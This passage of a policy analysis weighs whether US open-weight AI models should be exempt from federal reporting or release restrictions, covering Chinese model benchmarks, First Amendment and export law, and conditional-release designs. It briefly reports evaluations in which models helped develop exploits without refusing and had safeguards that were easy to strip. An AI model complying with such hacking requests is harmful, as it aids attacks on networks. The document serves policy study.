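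GLM-5.2 roughly matched the American models in mathematics and science, although most scores were so close to 100 that these tests could hardly have revealed a difference. It was clearly behind on long programming tasks and exploits. Companies that need answers to ordinary questions would lose little by choosing the Chinese model, which supports the economic argument. But in July an attacker would still have preferred an American model without safeguards, which weakens the claim that American open releases add no risk.

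K3 narrowed the difference later that month. It scored 32 percent on the exploit test, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. (CAISI's earlier assessment had given GLM-5.2 21.4.)

CAISI's findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but in ten longer tasks it never refused to develop an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But publicly known attacks never hijacked it, and CAISI thought it was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. Earlier Chinese models had done much worse, so a business worried about the security of Chinese models would need to assess each one separately.

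### Would a federal rule reduce the American supply?

American open models fell behind Chinese ones even though no federal reporting rule was slowing them down. The Manhattan Institute instead attributes the shortage of American open models to companies' release practices. It says American companies publish weights too irregularly for businesses to plan around future releases, and the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

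An exemption would change neither of these things, and it would not let US developers match Chinese prices that depend on subsidies. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A defender of the exemption can plausibly reply that fear of future restrictions also discourages investment, since a company might not pay for a large training run if officials could forbid it to publish the resulting model. The cost of filing a report is unlikely to have the same effect.

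A short test wouldn't give Chinese developers much of an advantage either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. At release, Amazon's Ergo was 111 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two weeks is about an eighth of that, so a test of that length could not alone account for the American lag.

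Policymakers who want more American open models have more direct tools than an exemption. The letter's signatories ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared datasets and testing tools. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. These measures would increase supply whether or not developers had to file reports.

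### When an American release would add something new

The comparison with Chinese models also supports exempting only releases that are no more dangerous than models already available. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-5.5 in late July 2026, attackers would have gained a model with no full Chinese substitute. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent on CAISI's exploit test, while the best Chinese model tested scored 32 percent.

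That advantage might not have lasted long. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a result the House committees cite. Blocking a release of GPT-5.5 in July might therefore have given defenders about two more months. Whether that delay would have justified blocking the release depends on how many flaws they could have fixed in that time.

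The advantage could last longer. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The House committees are more worried, and say that officials can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in areas such as hacking. Chinese competition would justify exempting more releases if the committees are right, and fewer if Ahmed is right, because an American release near the frontier would then often exceed anything Chinese developers had published.

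An open American model that outperformed the Chinese models would also help Chinese companies, which could download, study and build on it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI in factories, which makes China's industrial use of AI less dependent on advanced chips. That paper concerns Chinese open models, but American ones could presumably have the same effect. Officials who want to keep a lead over China therefore have some reason to be wary of open releases of the best American models, even if they want American models to be the world's default.

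Chinese models may not stay freely available, either. K3's licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, but some companies that sell access to it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The House committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would strengthen the case for building American alternatives but weaken the case for exempting them, because an American release would add more risk if there were fewer Chinese substitutes.

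### Applying the same rule to foreign models

Much of the complaint about unfairness would disappear if foreign developers had the same duties. MacCarthy proposes that the United States allow models into its market only if they comply with its safety rules, whether they are open or closed, foreign or domestic. He thinks the August framework gave up leverage by leaving out open models, since China would have had a reason to cooperate on safety in return for access.

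A reporting rule could be fairly simple to enforce if hosting sites and cloud companies declined to offer a model above the threshold until its developer had filed the required report. Moonshot would have some reason to comply, because its licence treats American hosting companies as a source of business. A Chinese developer that earned nothing in the United States would have less to lose, and its refusal would hurt the American companies using its model.

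A compute threshold would be hard to verify for Chinese models because American officials can't inspect a developer's training records in Beijing. Capability tests are easier to apply to foreign models because CAISI can download the weights and run the tests itself, as it did with GLM-5.2. *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. Businesses and defenders would then learn about the risks without the developer having to do anything, though the assessment would come too late to influence the release.

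Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work fully, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. An American rule would still affect American companies and foreign companies that want American customers, but someone could still publish a dangerous model elsewhere.

### Could hosting sites and cloud companies enforce a ban?

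MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail a safety review would rely on intermediaries for enforcement. People usually download weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to American law. He compares the ban to laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

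How well this works depends on what the intermediary can see:

- **Hosting sites** can remove a named model and refuse new uploads of the same file. But a file's digital fingerprint changes if someone alters even one weight, so the site would need to recognise renamed and modified versions by other means.
- **Cloud services that sell access to a model** know which models they offer, and can easily withdraw one.
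- **Companies that rent out servers** often don't know what software a customer is running. To find a banned model, they would have to inspect customers' machines, which would undermine the privacy that attracts many people to open weights.

Rules are easier to enforce on large models than on small ones. K3 is too big for a single standard server, so most people who want to run it will rent from a data centre, whereas a small model can run on a laptop without a cloud company. The largest models are also more likely to have the most dangerous abilities, which helps regulators, though smaller models keep improving.

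A ban would be much less effective once a Chinese developer has published a model, because people can also download it from foreign sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers and customers are the real enforcement problem, and he looks to cooperation with China to solve it.

Amodei criticises a different ban, which would stop American businesses from using Chinese open models. He argues that it would protect American AI companies from competition without reducing misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Removing a model from hosting sites would also stop some criminals, but mostly careless ones. Suppose 1,000 businesses and 10 criminal groups use a model. If removal stopped 95 percent of the businesses and 20 percent of the groups, the government would disrupt 950 businesses to stop two criminal groups.

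That trade could be worthwhile if the model could help cause a pandemic, but not if it only made phishing emails cheaper. The House committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use would not have prevented such an attack from abroad.

### Washington's debate over Chinese models

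The July 2026 proposals mixed several policies. Some officials wanted export controls or sanctions to punish Chinese companies for distilling American models, and others were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open weights. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models from around the world (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026)).

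MacCarthy says the campaign by Nvidia and Godfrey's association helped keep open models out of the August framework, but he thinks it "overshot its mark", because a voluntary review is very different from a ban. The difference is especially important for American developers, because an argument against punishing Moonshot for distillation is not a reason to excuse Meta from a safety test.

On July 31, the House Homeland Security Committee announced in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) that the investigation would consider whether companies and cyber defenders had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. The committees' November report compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme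 to remove that equipment, and the committees think AI models could be even harder to trace and replace.

Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These limits are much narrower than the ban under discussion in July and easier to enforce, because the government can write them into contracts. The bill of materials would also be useful for American models, since a hospital needs to know which model it is using before it can act on a report about a flaw. Also in November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

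The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, is a House bill to promote American open models. It dates from August 27 (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026)), and a subcommittee approved it on September 1. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) of Colorado, says it would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to using American open models and develop policies that help them compete. The department would also assess the risks of leading models from foreign adversaries and publish a comparison of their adoption, cost and performance with those of American models.

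As Evans describes it, the bill promotes open models but does not exempt them from reporting or restriction. The department could decide that a federal reporting rule was one of the barriers, but it would need evidence that the rule discouraged people from using American models. The public comparison could provide some of the missing adoption figures.

Only models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available would qualify for support, but many American products are built on Chinese weights. If a California start-up fine-tuned Qwen and published the result, officials would have to decide whether the start-up had developed the model or only modified it. They would face the same decision under an exemption limited to American open models. If they counted fine-tuning as development, a Chinese model could qualify after a small amount of extra training in the United States.

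## Does the law already protect the publication of weights?

Some lawyers think the law already provides part of the exemption that Congress or the White House could grant or refuse, because the First Amendment protects speech and export rules do not apply to published material.

No court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still called the question unclear in late October. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free-speech rights, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won*, but that case was about retaliation for the company's criticism. Restriction and reporting rules also raise different constitutional problems, because blocking a release may suppress speech, while requiring a report compels it.

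### The source-code cases

In the 1990s, US export rules covered encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text a programmer writes, to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form a computer converts that text into. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the case ended before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding precedent.

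Two other appeals courts went further. In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended protection to object code when one programmer shares it with another. But it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it conveyed.

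People who oppose limits on open models often rely on these cases. The Abundance Institute, for example, told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment constrains the government's power to limit the publication of such models. That constraint may help little in practice, since the defendant in *Corley* had First Amendment protection and still lost.

### Are weights speech?

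Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that code is speech only when people use it roughly as they use language. A Python programmer can read a short program and understand its author's idea. Nobody can do this with several billion numbers, and even an expert has to run the model or analyse it with other software. Rozenshtein therefore compares weights to object code. He also cites the law professor Orin Kerr's point that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

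In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, he, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield added that no human writes the weights either, because an automated training process produces them. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) similarly conclude that sharing weights is conduct.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply to the protest. Users might also have a right to run a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. He thinks the second exception rarely matters, since most people use closed models or access a model through the cloud.

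Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers whatever their source. That right may matter for open weights, because if a model exists only as a download, blocking the weights also blocks the answers. The same is true for a hospital that can't send its records to an outside server. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein accept that the First Amendment gives tools for expression some protection, though less than it gives speech itself.

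The best reply to Rozenshtein comes from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He says weights are data, not instructions. The instructions are in the separate program that runs the model. His argument then has three steps:

1. The text a language model learns from is speech, and choosing that text takes editorial judgement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive.
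2. Training encodes the compilation in the weights. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC.
3. Being unreadable doesn't stop the result from being speech. Nobody can read the raw contents of a CD or a digital photograph either.

The comparison with a photograph is the weakest part of the argument. Software turns a photograph's file into the same picture for everybody, whereas a model can produce answers that contradict one another and that its developer never imagined. Paradis concedes the difference but says courts have never required speech to convey a distinct or even intelligible idea, and gives instrumental music as an example.

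Paradis's point about editorial judgement is harder to dismiss, especially if a law targets a model's opinions. It helps much less against a law that targets a model's ability to break into a computer network. A court could accept that the weights are expressive and still decide, as in *Corley*, that the government is regulating what they do. Paradis also limits his argument to language models, so it wouldn't cover a model trained on proteins or DNA.

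### The 2026 ruling on gun files

The most important recent decision concerns files for 3D-printed guns. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who aren't registered or licensed gun manufacturers, and a company called Defense Distributed sued. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment can cover computer code but doesn't cover purely functional code. The person who wants protection has to show that the use in question communicates ideas. Courts should consider:

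- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
- what purpose the code serves;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The court rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code with a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use. It preferred to compare code with aeronautical charts, which contain information but have been treated by courts more like a compass than a book. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files were or how people used them. The court never decided whether files for printing guns are speech.

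Under this test, protection for weights could vary from one release to the next. A company that publishes a model so that businesses can run customer-service software would struggle to say what idea the weights convey. A university team might publish two small models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, so that other researchers can check its findings. That team would have a much better claim to protection, because it is using the weights to communicate with people who can analyse them. But small research models are far below the compute thresholds in federal rules, so releases like this are unlikely to need the protection.

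The ruling also weakens Paradis's case, because the court refused to treat all information as speech. It did not consider his argument about editorial judgement.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", a question on which the company says the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the justices asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). The petition was still pending in early December. Even a win for the company might not settle the status of weights, since a developer would still have to show that weights are "communicative".

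### What each view would let the government do

Deciding whether weights are speech determines how hard the government has to work to defend a restriction:

| How a court sees the publication of weights | Test | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that expresses nothing | Rational basis | The rule is a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim |
| A mixture of function and expression | Intermediate scrutiny | The rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to |
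| Pure speech | Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

One hypothetical rule would forbid anyone to publish weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. Another would delay a release for 45 days if government tests found that the model could break into well-defended networks and was better at it than any model people can already download.

Both rules would probably pass the rational-basis test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the second rule would have a good chance of surviving, but the first would be vulnerable because it covers many harmless models. The first would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. The second might survive it, since Paradis notes that laws protecting national security have sometimes passed this test. So even if weights are pure speech, the Constitution would require any restriction to be narrow, but it would not require a complete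 exemption for open weights.

Evidence of marginal risk would matter in court under either of the stricter tests. If an equally capable Chinese model were already on a public website, the government would find it hard to prove that blocking the American one prevented much harm.

Licensing raises a further problem because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A government order that keeps research secret is presumptively unconstitutional, and officials would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of an administrative licensing scheme for model releases. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required such schemes to decide quickly, allow prompt court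 review and put the burden of proof on the censor.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, with their time limits, hearings and court review, come fairly close to this standard, but an informal request to hold back a release, backed by the threat of export controls, does not. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights count as speech. That seems sensible, because without those protections a developer denied a hearing might wait months for a court to decide whether it was entitled to one.

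Irreversibility could also affect a lawsuit before any final ruling. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes Defense Distributed's earlier dispute with the federal government, in which the courts refused to let the company publish its files while the case continued, partly because nobody could have recalled them if the government had later won. A judge could treat weights the same way, so a developer with a good constitutional argument might still be unable to publish its model during the months when it was most valuable.

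Restrictions on Chinese models would raise a separate question, because foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download their models do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. But in 2025 the Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and found the government's national-security reasons sufficient under intermediate scrutiny.

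### Making a developer publish a report

A law that requires a public report compels a company to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts choose among three tests for such laws. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement. It lets the government require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Under the intermediate test, from *Central Hudson*, courts also consider whether the law demands more than it needs to. Both tests apply only to commercial speech. Courts normally apply the third test, strict scrutiny, to laws that compel other speech.

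Courts used to uphold most disclosure laws under *Zauderer*. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because they concerned abortion, a controversial topic. Judges have since disagreed about how much controversy rules out *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones in 2019, but courts have rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the danger.

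Two Ninth Circuit cases from 2024 involved requirements closer to AI safety reports. One concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. The other concerned a law that made online services assess the risks their products pose to children. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirements in both cases. In the second, it did so because businesses had to "opine on" possible harm.

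AI developers are now testing these precedents. California's AB 2013 requires them to post a high-level summary of their training data, and xAI sued to stop it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help customers compare models, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* and warned that xAI might still win later. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief supporting California, asking for substantial leeway for such laws (*Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force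 AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

On November 9 the same court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* says it allowed the state to demand figures for a company's own emissions and the energy it buys. It temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and on financial risk from climate change. The result roughly fits a pattern that Sokhansanj and Arnold see in the recent cases, in which plain facts about a product do better than judgements about harm. (Indirect emissions are also numbers, so the fit isn't perfect.)

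By this reasoning, Congress could probably require a developer to publish its model's score on a named hacking test. A requirement to state that the model poses a "catastrophic risk" would be easier to challenge in court, because it makes the company apply the government's category to its own product. Drafters can avoid much of the problem by asking which tests a developer ran and what the results were.

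None of this depends on whether the weights are open, with one possible exception. The two lenient tests apply only to commercial speech, and a non-profit that gives its model away isn't proposing a sale, so it could argue that a compulsory report about the model deserves strict scrutiny. Such a case is conceivable because the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act explicitly covers non-profits. Meta would find this argument harder to make, since it publishes weights as part of a business.

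### Reports that only an agency sees

A confidential report to the Commerce Department seems less intrusive than a public statement, because the company doesn't have to tell its customers anything. Businesses already have to file tax returns and many other forms, and those requirements don't raise a serious free-speech problem.

A reporting rule can raise First Amendment problems even if the reports stay confidential. California's law on risks to children kept the required reports confidential, but the Ninth Circuit still held that making a business write them compelled speech. It relied partly on a 2021 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the lists private. In 2011, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment firm's challenge to confidential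 filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, observing that the agency was the firm's only audience.

The safest federal reporting rule would therefore require developers to report facts to an agency. Biden's 2023 order mostly did this. The FRONTIER Act's public risk assessments are more vulnerable to legal challenge, for both open and closed developers.

### The export exclusion for published information

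Federal export rules have an exclusion that seems to fit open weights. Under section 734.7 of the Commerce Department's export regulations, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and the listed ways to publish include posting on a public website. Published material is generally outside the regulations, so nobody needs a licence to export it. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the exclusion as a loophole that officials recognise but can't practically close.

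The exclusion clearly covers a model that has been on Hugging Face for a month. It is less clear whether it protects the first upload, when the weights are still private and people abroad are about to receive them. The regulation's main definition is in the past tense, which suggests that unpublished weights remain controlled until release. On that reading, officials could require a licence for the upload.

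The Commerce Department's guidance has long favoured the view that publishing technology does not itself require an export licence. In questions and answers that used to accompany the regulation, the department told researchers that they needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. The current text also protects authors who submit work, including computer-readable datasets, to reviewers or conference organisers with the intention of publishing it. A developer that uploads its weights for everyone at once therefore has a good argument that it needs no export licence.

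That argument wouldn't cover an American company that sent its weights to a cloud host in another country two weeks before the public release, because the company would be exporting an unpublished model. The argument may also fail for models with restrictive licences. Llama's terms limit what some recipients may do, and the department could say that such a model isn't available without restrictions on further dissemination. A developer with a simple, permissive licence would be safer.

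More importantly, the exclusion is a regulation, and the Commerce Department can change it. It already has exceptions for some published encryption software and for certain gun files posted online ready for 3D printing, all of which remain controlled. The department could add another for weights above a capability threshold. Since foreigners can access anything on a public American website, such an export rule would in effect regulate domestic publication and revive the First Amendment dispute.

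Sanctions law has a similar provision, but only Congress can remove it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions, doesn't let them regulate trade in "information or informational materials". A user of Chinese models could argue that weights qualify. But the provision excludes some export-controlled material, and it doesn't limit the Commerce Department's separate export powers.

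### What agencies can do without a new statute

The reporting duty in the 2023 order rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 lets the President require reports and inspect records when "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department routinely uses this power to survey industries that supply the armed forces. Officials could argue that AI is now such an industry, and that the government can't plan for its military use without knowing who is training powerful models and how well those developers protect them.

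Section 705 doesn't require an emergency, so critics had a weak argument when they objected that none justified using the Act. Their stronger objection was that Congress wrote the Act to make sure the country could produce what it needs for its defence, not to supervise the safety of commercial software. The force of that objection depends on what an official asks, because whether a foreign government could steal a model is plainly a defence matter, but whether the model gives bad medical advice is not. No court settled the dispute before President Trump revoked the order.

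The Act also limits the government's power to publish information that companies submit in confidence, so it suits reports to an agency better than public ones. The power in section 705 lapses unless Congress renews it. Section 705 only lets officials gather information, so they cannot use it to stop a release.

The government's main existing tool for restriction is export control, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Using it as a general licensing system would invite another objection under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher favour licensing model releases but conclude that it would require a new law. However, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) carries a note from the sponsoring institute calling the analysis a starting point, since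 the subject is outside the institute's expertise.

The doctrine is a much smaller threat to reporting rules, because a rule with filing costs as low as the 2024 proposal's is hard to call a matter of vast economic importance.

### When the law would require an exemption

| Legal ground | Exemption from restriction | Exemption from reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are pure speech | Required where a rule is too broad, but a narrow rule could survive | Not required if the report sticks to relevant facts |
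| Weights are partly functional | Permitted; a targeted rule would probably survive | Permitted |
| Weights are purely functional | Permitted | Permitted |
| Limits on compelled speech | Not relevant | Could protect any developer from having to publish opinions about risk, and perhaps non-profits from more |
| Published-information exclusion | Required for export licences, until the Commerce Department changes the rule | Not relevant |
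| An agency has no authority to act | The rule fails for open and closed models alike | The same |

Only the export exclusion now exempts open weights specifically, and the department that wrote it can narrow it. The First Amendment might one day provide more durable protection, but only against restrictions, and probably only against broad ones.

Congress can protect the publication of weights more than the Constitution requires. A closed developer might complain that an exemption treats it unequally, but Mark and Scher think equal-protection claims about release rules are unlikely to succeed, and a court would normally accept any reasonable ground for the distinction. The complaint would be more serious if Paradis is right that models are pure speech, because the government would be favouring some speakers over others. A closed developer could then also cite the exemption as evidence that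 the rule wasn't necessary.

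## What would a partial or conditional exemption look like?

Congress could exempt open-weight models from restriction but not from reporting, or exempt them only until they pass some limit. Officials, researchers and think tanks have developed several such designs. They disagree about whether the exemption should end with strong evidence of harm, a bad test result, a large training run or a large budget. One recent proposal instead offers companies an antitrust privilege if they publish tested models.

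### No restrictions until the evidence supports them

In NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of the agency's July 2024 report on open weights, officials weighed three options:

- Restrict the weights of some models through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. This could keep a model trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons. But it would hamper safety research, might push investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models.
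- Monitor powerful models and prepare to respond. This would give the government time to hire experts and aim its rules at specific risks. But it would be expensive, and compelled disclosures could burden small companies and expose trade secrets.
- Leave open weights alone, or promote them with subsidies and government purchasing. This would burden developers least and might bring universities back into research that companies now dominate. But officials would know little about new risks, and a model that created a novel biological or cyber threat could reach anyone.

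NTIA chose monitoring because, according to its *Recommendations*, there was too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have made that evidence harder to gather, because researchers learn about open models by using them.

This design therefore exempts open weights from restriction for now, but not from reporting or testing. NTIA wanted the government to require audits of some models where it had the authority. Those audits would mostly apply to closed models, especially ones more capable than any open model, because their abilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. For open models, officials would decide which ones needed testing before their developers released the weights, and would publish the results as far as possible.

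The agency used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A restriction works best during that period, since nobody can remove an ability from the open models that already have it. For each risk, officials would therefore choose in advance the warning signs to watch, a threshold for each sign and a set of possible responses. They would consider restricting weights only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Even then, another measure, such as controls on laboratory materials, might work better.

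The main weakness of the plan is that officials may have too little time to act. In October 2026, Lee and Barry put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. If officials needed two months to test a new closed model and another month to decide that its abilities are dangerous, they would have three or four months left to write a rule and bring it into force. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule was still a proposal after four months. Officials would probably need an emergency power that Congress had already granted.

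NTIA also left the thresholds for later, but it warned against relying on a model's size. The definition in Biden's 2023 order referred to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

The plan also needs both of its parts, the freedom to publish and the evidence meant to justify it. NTIA pointed to the reporting duty in Biden's order as one way to collect that evidence, but the duty ended in January 2025. Since then, developers have remained free to publish, and the government has had no general power to make them supply the evidence. According to press accounts, the August 2026 framework exempts open models from the tests, which moves policy further from NTIA's advice.

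### Openness that depends on a test

Another approach would let developers publish a model only after tests show that publication is safe enough. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose this in *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They expect most models to remain freely available. A model that exceeds a risk threshold but would be useful to science could be shared only with approved researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares health data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, which lets them run experiments on a model without getting a copy of its weights.

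Tse and colleagues use a similar idea to sort models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a model in the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even after other people strip the model's safeguards. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, such as releasing the model in stages, restricting who can download it, or offering it as a service while testing continues. A model in the red zone stays unreleased until it passes a new evaluation.

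To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and how much harm society could absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging these factors together but give no formula, so two careful people could easily put the same model in different zones. That may be acceptable in a voluntary framework, but a federal agency that blocked a release would have to defend its choice in court and would need a more definite standard.

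Most of the yellow zone's precautions also end when the developer publishes the weights. Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened its API, and published the weights last. This gave defenders a head start, but the published model's safeguards were still easy to get past. A developer should therefore publish a yellow-zone model's weights only if something relevant has changed, for example if defenders have fixed the flaws the model can exploit or the developer has removed the dangerous ability.

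Limiting downloads to approved users avoids this problem only while nobody leaks the file. Suppose each approved user has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a year. With 20 users, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5 percent

With 500 users it is:

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92 percent

A small research programme might keep the weights private, but one large enough to serve ordinary hospitals and businesses probably could not. Sandboxes protect the weights better, but they don't let a hospital keep its records on its own computers.

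There is also no agreed test for deciding who may publish what. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 model in 2025 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no shared standard for checking. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop one. A developer might then have to present a safety case, a structured argument with specific safety claims and the evidence for each.

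Under this design, developers would earn an exemption from restriction by taking a test, so Congress could hardly exempt them from testing too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises a serious objection to any rule of this type. If a model is regulated only when someone finds a dangerous ability in it, its developer has a reason not to look. Officials or independent testers could look instead, as the National Security Agency does under the June 2026 order, but someone still has to decide which models to examine.

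### The European exemption and its ceiling

The European Union's AI Act already contains an exemption for open models, but sufficiently powerful models do not qualify. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four open-source exemptions in the Act. Two, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), apply to developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose, with some exceptions, if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video.

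| Duty | Open model without "systemic risk" | Open model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a technical file for the authorities, including test results | Exempt | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
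| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | Does not apply | Applies |

The last row comes from *Article 55*. No duty in the table requires a developer to get permission before a release, so the exemption is mainly from reporting.

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers from the technical file only if they publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption partly follows what a download reveals. Developers must still summarise the training data, which a download doesn't reveal, but they don't have to provide the test results in the technical file, which are also missing from a download.

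The licence must also allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the European Commission adds that the developer may not charge for this. Llama and Kimi K3 might fail this condition because their licences contain restrictions.

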